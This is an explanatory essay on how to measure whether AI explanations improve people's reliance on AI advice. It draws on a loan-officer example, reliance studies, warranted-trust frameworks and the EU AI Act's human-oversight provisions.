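
accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

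Without an explanation, she accepts 80 percent of right advice and 50 percent of wrong advice, so she is right in 74 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). The bank then tries two panels. A *persuasive* panel makes every recommendation sound sensible, which raises both of her acceptance rates by 10 points. A *checkable* panel shows the bank records behind each recommendation, so she can spot some of the model's mistakes.

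| | No panel | Persuasive panel | Checkable panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Officer's accuracy | 74% | 80% | 82% |
| Model's errors let through, out of all cases | 10% | 12% | 6% |
| Overall agreement with the model | 74% | 84% | 74% |

The persuasive panel makes the officer more accurate, but she now accepts 12 of the model's errors in every 100 applications, up from 10. Her accuracy is 80 percent, the same as the bank would get by accepting all the model's advice without her. She is more accurate than the model only when she uses the checkable panel.

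If the bank chose by overall agreement, it would pick the wrong panel. Agreement rises by 10 points with the persuasive panel. It stays at 74 percent with the checkable one, because she accepts four more pieces of right advice and four fewer pieces of wrong advice per 100 applications. A trust questionnaire is no better, because she usually fills it in once for the whole system, so her answers cover right and wrong advice together. Questionnaires are still the most common measure of trust. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies and found that 24 measured trust only by self-report and two only by behaviour.

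### When accepting more advice improves accuracy

If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by the same amount, *d*, the officer gains p × d right answers by accepting more right advice and loses (1 − p) × d by accepting more wrong advice. Her accuracy changes by:

p × d − (1 − p) × d = d × (2p − 1)

For the persuasive panel, this is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 points. Accepting more advice indiscriminately therefore improves accuracy whenever the model is right more than half the time. The same panel would add 8 points with a model that is right 90 percent of the time, and nothing with one that is right half the time. An experimenter who uses an accurate AI can therefore find that explanations improve decisions even if they only persuade people to accept more of its advice.

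In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI fused its advice into one recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down. But people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7 percent of the time) than without them (40.0 percent). The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. The estimate for wrong advice is also imprecise. If the true rate without explanations is 40 percent, the reported interval allows a rate with explanations between about 32 and 44 percent.

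The break-even point of one half depends on the task. When there are more than two options, a person can reject wrong advice and still pick a wrong answer. If she finds the right answer in a share *q* of the cases where she rejects wrong advice, the change in accuracy is d × [p − q × (1 − p)]. If *q* is one third, accepting more advice raises accuracy as long as the AI is right more than a quarter of the time.

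The threshold can move the other way when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose that rejecting advice only means looking into a case further, and that acting on wrong advice does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary check. Accepting all advice is then better than rejecting it all only if the AI is right more than ten times out of eleven, or about 91 percent of the time.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that researchers should separate how often people follow advice from how well they tell cases apart. The paper does this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. A simpler comparison makes the point for the loan example. If the officer followed 74 percent of the advice at random, she would be right 64.4 percent of the time, so she owes 9.6 points of her actual accuracy to telling good advice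 from bad. In a two-option task, this contribution is always:

2 × p × (1 − p) × (a − w)

The persuasive panel leaves the contribution at 9.6 points because the gap between her two acceptance rates is still 30 points. The checkable panel widens the gap to 55 points, which raises the contribution to 17.6 points.

### What the person would have decided alone

Accepting advice doesn't always mean relying on it. If a loan officer already thinks an applicant will default and the model also predicts default, she would have given the same answer without it. To account for this, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that use her judgement from before and after she sees the advice.

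Among cases where a person's initial answer was wrong and the advice was right, *relative AI reliance* is the share in which she switched to the right answer. Among cases where her initial answer was right and the advice was wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share in which she kept her answer.

Suppose that in 100 applications the officer's initial answer is right for 60 of the 80 on which the model is right, and for 15 of the 20 on which it is wrong. She keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with it. The acceptance rates in the earlier table then imply the following:

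| | No panel | Persuasive panel | Checkable panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (relative AI reliance) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |

She would have been right 75 percent of the time alone, compared with 74 percent with the model's help. The model's advice corrected only four of her mistakes and led her to abandon five right answers. She accepted right advice 64 times, or 80 percent of the time, which looked respectable without a panel, but in 60 of those cases she already had the right answer.

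*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, reports that researchers differ on how to count cases where the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer are all right. Some would call this appropriate reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' approach leaves such cases out. The review finds little research on whether the competing approaches are valid across fields. A reader comparing "appropriate reliance" between papers should check which cases each figure includes.

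These two measures also need a lot of data. In a study with ten cases per person, a participant may see only one or two where she is right and the AI is wrong, so her relative self-reliance could be 0, 50 or 100 percent largely by luck.

Asking people for an initial answer can itself change how they use the advice. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that *cognitive forcing*, a family of techniques that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, can reduce overreliance. One such technique is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The bank's officers may therefore be more careful in an experiment that records initial answers than they are in their normal work.

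These measures can show trade-offs that a single accuracy figure would not. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only the importance of each feature, by 0.3 to 32.9 percent (a 99 percent interval). But they had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation, by 1.0 to 24.6 percent (a 95 percent interval). The examples seem to have made people more willing to switch to the AI's advice, whether or not it was correct. Both intervals are wide, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

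### Longer explanations and confidence in each answer

In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it was correct. This result led many researchers to doubt that explanations prevent overreliance. More recently, researchers have studied whether the fluent explanations that language models write have the same effect.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of AI explanations. In this part of their research, 179 people each saw 40 answers from one of three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o) and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and others with only a statement of certainty, such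 as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. To test whether people were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues used the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, so long explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

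Both scores probably understate what people can do. Steyvers and colleagues varied the statement of certainty regardless of how likely the model was to be right, so anyone who took "I am sure" seriously was misled at least half the time. Another group of participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, and their AUC was about 0.6, still far below the 0.75 to 0.78 that the models' internal probabilities achieved. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

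When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence better matched whether the answers were correct. But their answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they changed it, they were right in 33 percent of cases, while the model had been right in 39 percent of the same cases. Knowing when to distrust advice improves a decision only if the person can find a better answer or pass the case to someone who can.

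### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* measured both acceptance rates directly. 308 people each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious language model called Theta that was right half the time. Theta's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. The table shows how often people's final answers matched Theta's.

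| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. Explanations alone raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points, which is what a bank would want from its panel.

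People's ratings of how well Theta justified its answers help to explain the difference. On a seven-point scale, they rated right answers 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51 when Theta gave an explanation, compared with 4.45 and 3.90 when it gave only sources. The explanations raised the ratings considerably, but those higher ratings were no guide to whether Theta was right. This measure is closer to perceived explainability than to perceived understanding, though a feeling of understanding from the same text could be just as uninformative.

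Most deployed systems are right more than half the time, and this changes which design comes out ahead. Applying the acceptance rates in the table to an AI that is right 80 percent of the time gives these figures:

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Accuracy, AI right 80% of the time | 58.1% | 66.0% | 65.1% | 68.5% |
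| AI's errors let through, AI right 80% of the time | 15.6% | 16.6% | 13.6% | 15.4% |

Sources alone lead to the best decisions with the less accurate AI. Once the AI is right more than about 75 percent of the time, explanations alone lead to better decisions than sources alone, although people also accept the most wrong advice with them. This projection assumes that people would treat a better AI the same way as Theta, but they might accept more of its advice, including the wrong advice. All four figures for the better AI are below 80 percent, so on questions this hard people would do best to accept all of its advice.

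Contradictions in an explanation seemed to make some people doubt the answer. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted the wrong answer in 83.3 percent of decisions when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 percent when it contradicted itself. The second figure is still high, given that the evidence against the answer was in the same paragraph. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so those questions may also have differed in other ways.

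### Trust, explanations and checking the evidence

In that experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source link. Participants clicked on at least one link in about a quarter of the cases that had any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so part of this gap may reflect how careful they were.

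In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking much easier. They asked 208 people to judge eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict and a certainty score, and the two documents behind the verdict could be opened on the same page. People then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. A random third saw an explanation of the verdict, another third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw only a restatement of the verdict and score.

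| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdict were not significant. Explanations did reduce checking, but this had no detectable effect on how many wrong verdicts people used. Perhaps the explanations summarised the documents well enough, or one document was often sufficient. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence protected people from misleading explanations, but their experiment can't confirm this because every group had that access.

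The explanations did not change how much people trusted the AI either, but trust was related to what people said they relied on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that includes the same experiment, reports that participants with higher trust scores more often said they had based their decisions on the explanations (a correlation of 0.26) and less often on the evidence (−0.29). These correlations are modest, and causation could run in either direction. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," but others may have lost trust because they checked.

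If the first direction is right, an explanation that raises trust would also make people less likely to look at the evidence that could show them the AI is wrong. People went along with the AI in 50 percent of the trials where they said they had used the evidence, compared with 64 percent of the trials where they had not.

One problem with the trust results is that the trust scale includes items on whether people would feel comfortable acting on the AI's information, which is why Sun renames it "subjective reliance." The scale's correlation of 0.425 with actual use of the AI's verdicts therefore partly measures whether people did what they said they would do.

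The published correlations also contradict each other. Across all participants, those with higher trust tended to use the AI's verdicts more, but within each of the three groups the reported correlation is negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Both results could hold only if the groups differed greatly in average trust and in average use of the verdicts, and they hardly differed in either. One set of figures must contain an error. The positive correlation fits the participants' comments better, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the other correlations with trust deserve some caution too.

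### When people can check the answer

The strongest evidence that explanations can improve decisions comes from experts who inspect images for work. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two preregistered experiments. In one, factory workers inspected products for quality, and in the other, radiologists made 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays for lung lesions. Some participants saw only the AI's output, and others also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. Participants with heatmaps performed better in both experiments, and in manufacturing their median error rate was a fifth of the other group's.

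A lower error rate could come from experts indiscriminately accepting an accurate AI's advice more often. Comparing the experts with the AI alone tests for this. Blind acceptance can at best match the AI's accuracy, so if people with heatmaps make fewer errors than the AI, they must be catching some of its mistakes. Readers can look for this comparison, or for the two acceptance rates, in any paper that claims explanations improve performance.

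The result is still unusual. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's decisions between AI assistance with and without explanations.

Fok and Weld argue that most explanations don't help because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, a property they call *verifiability*. Describing how the AI reasoned isn't enough. A heatmap on a circuit board, for example, shows an inspector where to check for a scratch. If she sees none in the highlighted area, she has good grounds to overrule the AI, even if she doesn't know how it works.

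Whether someone can check an explanation depends on what they know as well as on the explanation. In the signature experiment by Hamm and colleagues, coloured pixels also showed people where to look, but didn't help them judge signatures more accurately. Most people don't know which differences between two signatures indicate a forgery, though a handwriting expert might have benefited. The long explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues often concerned specialist subjects, where participants could not check the claims from their own knowledge.

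Checking also has to take less time than doing the whole task. People who clicked on Theta's sources averaged 2.11 minutes per question, compared with 1.08 minutes for people who ignored them. An officer with a queue of applicants may not want to double the time she spends on each. Putting the evidence on the same page probably helps. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, though the fact-checking task may also have encouraged them to read more carefully.

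Loan decisions are hard to verify because nothing on a panel can show the officer today whether an applicant will repay in three years. She can only check the inputs, for instance by noticing that one of the "missed payments" was a bank error. A panel that lists factors and their weights may give her a strong feeling of understanding but little to check. A link to the payment records might improve her decisions more, even if it adds less to that feeling.

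Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also favour verification, but of a different kind. They want qualified experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of giving users explanations of models too complex to explain. A bank could learn from such tests how accurate its model is, and so whether officers should generally follow it, but an officer could not use them to identify which individual recommendations are wrong unless they also showed where the model tends to fail.

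### Adding perceived understanding to the test

To find out whether a feeling of understanding leads to better reliance, a researcher has to measure that feeling alongside the two acceptance rates. Warren and colleagues did not ask people how well they understood the AI, and the experiments with Theta and with Röber and colleagues' house prices did not include this question either.

One way to analyse such data is a regression for the chance that a person accepts a piece of advice:

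acceptance = β₀ + β₁ × right + β₂ × understanding + β₃ × (right × understanding)

The variable "right" is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each extra point of perceived understanding, acceptance of wrong advice changes by β₂ and acceptance of right advice changes by β₂ + β₃. If β₂ is positive and β₃ is zero, people who feel they understand more accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. If β₃ is positive, the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice is wider, so they are telling the two apart better.

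Suppose each additional point of perceived understanding is associated with a 5-percentage-point increase in acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice, and a panel raises perceived understanding by half a point. If perceived understanding causes the acceptance, the panel will raise both acceptance rates by 2.5 percentage points. With a model that is right 80 percent of the time, accuracy will rise by 1.5 percentage points, and the officers will let through one more of the model's errors in every 200 applications. The bank would see higher understanding, more acceptance and better decisions, even though the officers would be no better at spotting a wrong flag.

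Many papers, including *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, analyse acceptance in odds instead of percentage points, so effects of equal size can be different changes in percentage points. Raising acceptance of right advice from 80 to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 4 to 1 up to 9 to 1. The same increase in odds raises acceptance of wrong advice from 50 to 69 percent. A paper could accurately report that the effect did not depend on whether the advice was right (no interaction), even though acceptance of wrong advice rose by almost twice as many points. The raw percentages are therefore more useful to readers than the interaction term alone.

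The researcher also has to decide how often the AI should be wrong. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, a participant who sees 40 cases will see only two errors, too few to estimate β₂ well. Making the AI wrong half the time solves this, but people may notice and become more suspicious than they would be of the real system. One compromise is to keep the error rate realistic and recruit more people, so that there are enough errors in total across participants.

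## Deciding when a gain in trust or adoption is warranted

Once a bank knows that its panel has raised officers' trust in the loan model, or that more officers now use the model, it has to decide whether the gain is warranted. Researchers disagree about how to judge this. Some ask whether people are using a good system, and others ask whether people's trust depends on how good the system is. Others doubt that explanations can do much to make trust appropriate.

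### The case for getting good systems used

An accurate loan model can't prevent bad loans if nobody uses it. Afroogh and colleagues, who are critics of explainable AI, mention a system called Kuro that was 90 percent accurate but had only 10 percent user engagement. If people avoid such a system because they feel they don't understand it, increasing their sense of understanding does good, even if they learn little. For example, the diagrams in Cadario and colleagues' experiments made people more willing to use medical AI. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, set strict conditions for good trust but accept that trust without a proper basis may sometimes benefit everyone affected.

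People may be avoiding the system for other reasons. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which acceptance depended on the difficulty of the task, the field, and whether users could modify the algorithm's recommendations. If the same is true of the loan officers, letting them adjust a score might increase use more than explaining it would.

A more basic problem is that the argument works only for good systems, and ratings of understanding don't show whether a system is good. The same panel could increase the use of a badly outdated model. A supporter could answer that the bank's risk department should check the model, and that the panel only has to get officers to use it. This division of labour is reasonable if the department keeps checking and nobody expects the officers to catch errors the department misses.

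### Trust that responds to what the system can do

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. A system is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", such as predicting defaults accurately or not discriminating by race, if it can keep to it. Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

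They illustrate this with a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good models and good interfaces, so she will often be right that the model is good. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, her trust would not change, so it is unwarranted even while the model is good.

This suggests a test: measure trust, change how good the system really is, and measure trust again. To find out what an explanation contributes, the bank would have to do this both with and without the panel. In this invented example, officers rate their trust on a five-point scale after working through old applications:

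| | Sound model | Degraded model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No panel | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Reassuring panel | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Informative panel | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The reassuring panel raises trust by 0.5 points for both the sound model and the degraded one, so none of that gain is a response to the model's quality. The informative panel raises trust by 0.3 points for the sound model and lowers it by 0.5 for the degraded one. A bank that tested only the sound model would choose the reassuring panel because it raises trust more.

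Passing this test doesn't mean the level of trust is right because, as Ferrario and Loi point out, a causal link between trustworthiness and trust doesn't justify any specific amount of trust. If officers' trust fell from 4.8 to 4.5 when the model's accuracy fell from 90 to 60 percent, their trust would be responding to the model's quality but would still be much too high. Conversely, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted, as with the user who trusts a good model because they like its interface.

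Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from understanding how the model reasons and finding that this matches one's idea of good reasoning. *Extrinsic* trust comes from evidence of how the model behaves, such as test results, a track record or an expert's opinion. Someone with no idea what makes a good credit decision cannot gain intrinsic trust in a loan model, however simple it is. Mistakenly feeling that one understands a model does not warrant either kind of trust.

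Ferrario and Loi define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. An explanation therefore fosters warranted trust only if it gives users a sound reason to think the AI is reliable and they check it less as a result. They doubt that explanations do this, because testing an AI on many cases is a more direct way to establish its reliability, and a doctor who studies an explanation is monitoring the AI more closely.

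They think explanations may instead give *patients* a reason to trust the doctor and the AI as a pair. In their example, a dermatologist and an AI disagree about whether a patient has skin cancer. The dermatologist hesitates to overrule the AI because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. Then a heatmap shows that the AI's verdict depended mostly on pixels far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. The patient can trust the pair more because the doctor doesn't trust the AI completely.

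The first half of this argument depends heavily on the definition of trust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, so by their definition a doctor can trust an AI and still check it. The second half depends on whether explanations help doctors catch errors. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice accompanied by explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

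### When there isn't time to explain

Sometimes an explanation fails even though both sides are honest and willing. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, show how with a mathematical model. An explainer knows N concepts and shares K of them with the listener. To explain a new idea, she tries one concept after another until she finds one the listener already knows, which she can then connect to the new idea. If all her concepts are connected to one another, the expected number of attempts is:

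N / (K + 1)

With 300 concepts, 10 of them shared, this is about 27 attempts. With only two shared, it is 100.

Neither side knows how much they share, and each failed attempt at an explanation suggests that it is less than they thought. If they start out considering every amount of overlap equally likely, the first attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of working. If it fails, the second has a 1 in 3 chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 1 in 4 chance. Suppose an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 1 in 5. They should then give up after three failures, even though the fourth attempt would still have a 1 in 5 chance of working.

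Truong and colleagues conclude that people who use complex AI will sometimes have to either reject advice they can't understand or accept it on trust. They call trust an "inferior substitute" for explanation, because people cannot adapt or teach what they accept on trust. They recommend that AI systems build track records that others can verify, and compare this to how people trust calculators.

The model shows that explanations can fail for lack of time, but not how often they do. The loan officer may not need to understand much of the system to handle one application. If she can see that the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake, she has a reason to question the flag.

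The model also assumes that both sides know when an explanation has succeeded. But people may stop asking questions once they *feel* they understand, and the placebic texts in the nutrition app suggest that this can happen without any real explanation. Truong and colleagues similarly worry that convincing but spurious explanations from language models may lead people to demand fewer explanations in future.

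If an AI's advice is hard to explain, that is also no evidence that the advice is good. People who receive such advice need some other basis for trusting it, and they may not have one.

### Verifying systems instead of explaining them

Afroogh and colleagues reject the assumption that explanations help users calibrate their trust. They cite an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging each one on its content. They criticize *post-hoc* explanations, which developers add to models too complex to understand directly, not models simple enough to understand without them.

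They also argue that post-hoc explanation is self-defeating. If the simpler model used to explain the original imitates it completely and faithfully, the original was never a black box and needed no second model. If it doesn't, people need a further explanation of how the two models differ, and so on without end.

This argument treats faithfulness as all or nothing. A simple rule that agrees with the loan model on 95 percent of applications could be useful to an officer who knows that figure, even without a third model to explain the other 5 percent. However, Afroogh and colleagues point out that explanations tend to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary. In the loan example, that boundary is where the model only just flags or passes applicants, and those are the applicants an officer most needs help with.

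They also consider having experts check the explanations, but argue that an expert's approval would not make an unfaithful explanation true. They would rather have experts check the system's outputs, and compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades because clinical trials showed that it worked, although scientists still don't fully understand how.

Some evidence does favor explanations. Heatmaps helped the radiologists and factory workers described earlier, probably because these experts could check the highlighted areas themselves.

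### Passengers and pilots

People can reasonably trust medicines and airlines without knowing how a drug or an autopilot works. A patient who takes paracetamol relies on trials, regulators and pharmacists, and her trust would be just as reasonable if she admitted that she had no idea how the drug works. This comparison could support trusting AI without understanding it, but it doesn't show that a mistaken feeling of understanding is a good reason to trust something.

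A feeling of understanding can still lead people to trust the right systems if someone else controls which systems they see. Suppose a regulator approved only reliable loan models, and loan officers trusted every approved model that came with a pleasant explanation. Their trust would be appropriate as long as the regulator kept out unreliable models. But it would be unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because the officers would trust a bad model just as much if its explanation were equally pleasant.

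This defence therefore depends on independent verification. The tests have to cover the kinds of cases the system will be used on, since a model tested on salaried applicants may do badly with the self-employed. Someone also has to keep monitoring the system's performance, because applicants and the economy change.

The defence fails when the user is the last person who can catch an error. An airline pilot needs to know when the autopilot is wrong, and the Airbus crash in Lee and See's review shows what can happen when pilots trust it too much. A passenger doesn't need to know, because she could do nothing about it. A loan applicant is in the passenger's position, while the loan officer is in the pilot's if the bank is relying on her to catch the model's mistakes.

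Organisations can easily overestimate this last check. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, researcher Johannes Walter says too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about AI once a person is overseeing it.

### Four results an evaluator might find

An evaluator who has measured both kinds of understanding can use the results to decide what to do next:

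| Perceived understanding | Demonstrated understanding | What the evaluator may conclude | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | People learned something and feel that they did. Any extra trust may rest on what they learned. | Check that trust falls when the system gets worse and that people accept less wrong advice. |
| Up | Flat | People feel they understand more, with no sign that they do. Extra trust is no evidence of better judgement. | Revise the explanation. Don't count on users to catch errors. If use still rises, make sure that independent tests justify it. |
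| Flat | Up | People learned something without feeling that they understand more. Flat trust would not make the explanation a failure. | Keep the explanation and measure reliance. Consider showing people what they got right. |
| Flat | Flat | The explanation probably taught people little. Any extra trust came from something else, such as reassurance or design. | Find out what raised the trust. Redesign or drop the explanation. |

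"Flat" should mean that the study was precise enough to rule out a gain worth having. A non-significant result from 20 people, or from a quiz that was far too hard, doesn't rule one out.

A drop in trust alongside a rise in both kinds of understanding can also be a success, if people have learned that the system is poor.

### A music recommender and a clinical decision aid

Suppose a music service adds the line "Because you listen to a lot of cello music" to its recommendations. Listeners say they understand the service better and use it more, but they are no better at predicting what it will recommend. This is the "up, flat" result, and it does little harm here, because a bad recommendation wastes only a few seconds and listeners can judge it by ear. Jacovi and colleagues would hardly call this trust, because in their account trust requires risk.

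It would be different if a record company had paid the service to recommend the song. The listener may enjoy the song, but she also trusts the service to choose music for her and not for an advertiser, and she can't check that by listening. The acceptance argument can justify her trust in the quality of the recommendations, but it can't justify a false statement about the reason for them.

The same result would be much more worrying for a clinical decision aid that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor often can't tell straight away whether a warning is right, and a missed case could kill the patient. According to Afroogh and colleagues, explanations led physicians to rely too much on sepsis prediction models and use them unsupervised. It later emerged that the models were detecting patterns in hospital workflow rather than the biology of the disease.

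Four kinds of physician that Ferrario and Loi describe show why a hospital can't judge such an aid by trust or use alone:

- A trained physician has used the aid many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed its logic with the engineers. He has good reason to monitor it less.
- An enthusiast also monitors it very little, but because he likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it.
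- A careful physician thinks the aid is useful but still checks its output for obvious errors.
- A sceptic started the job a few days ago, has never used the aid and reasonably doesn't trust it yet.

The trained physician and the enthusiast might give the same answers on a trust questionnaire and use the aid equally often. A hospital that wanted the highest trust score would prefer the enthusiast to the careful physician, who may be safer for patients. To tell the four apart, the hospital could test them on old cases, including some the aid got wrong, before they use it with patients.

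### What a vendor has reason to measure

A vendor that measures only satisfaction and uptake can sell the more persuasive product without intending to deceive anyone. If it tries several panels and keeps the one with the best ratings and the most use, a panel that reveals the loan model's weakness with self-employed applicants will probably lose to one that describes the model in vague, reassuring terms. In the experiment on explanations as a sign of competence, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A vendor that chose by satisfaction would have discarded those designs.

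Competition corrects this only if customers can see the errors. Listeners soon notice bad recommendations, but a bank may not learn about a bad loan for years, and it may never find out that someone it rejected would have repaid. Jacovi and colleagues consider the difference between warranted and unwarranted trust an ethical issue, but acknowledge that some organisations may ignore it unless regulation requires them to address it.

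Buyers can also change what the vendor measures. A bank could ask for quiz scores alongside satisfaction ratings, the share of wrong advice that users accept, and trust ratings from users of a deliberately degraded version. If the vendor has measured only satisfaction and uptake, the bank should run these tests itself before relying on its officers to catch errors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

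The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess people's credit. Article 13 of the Act requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", where deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as banks. It also requires the systems to come with instructions that contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information".

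Article 14 covers human oversight. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system
- "correctly interpret" its output
- "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
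- intervene in its operation or stop it

Neither article requires people to feel that they understand the system, to be satisfied with it or to trust it. Words such as "properly", "correctly" and "appropriately" describe what people can do, so high ratings of perceived understanding would be weak evidence that a system meets these requirements. But Article 14 requires only that people be *enabled* to understand the system, and includes no test of whether they do.

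The requirement on automation bias is also limited, because an officer can know that people rely too much on AI and still rely on it too much herself when she has a long queue. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The bank, for example, decides how many applications each officer must handle in a day.

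These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as credit assessment, employment and education. For AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices, which could include the sepsis aid, Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028.

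The National Law Review does not list music recommenders among high-risk uses. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content. The European Commission's summary of these duties does not mention explaining recommendations.

The Act also gives rights to some of the people affected by AI decisions. Under Article 86, a person whom such a decision significantly harms can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a medical device. A rejected loan applicant could have this right when a patient does not. It is less clear when the right takes effect, because Article 86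 is in Chapter IX, while the postponed rules are in Chapter III, which also defines the high-risk systems that Article 86 relies on.

The consumer organisation BEUC says explanations of AI decisions must enable people to challenge those decisions effectively (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). A bank could test this by giving people rejection letters based on records that contain a mistake, such as a payment wrongly marked as missed, and counting how many people find it. Asking whether they felt they understood the decision could be misleading, because someone who thinks they know why the bank rejected them may see no reason to appeal.
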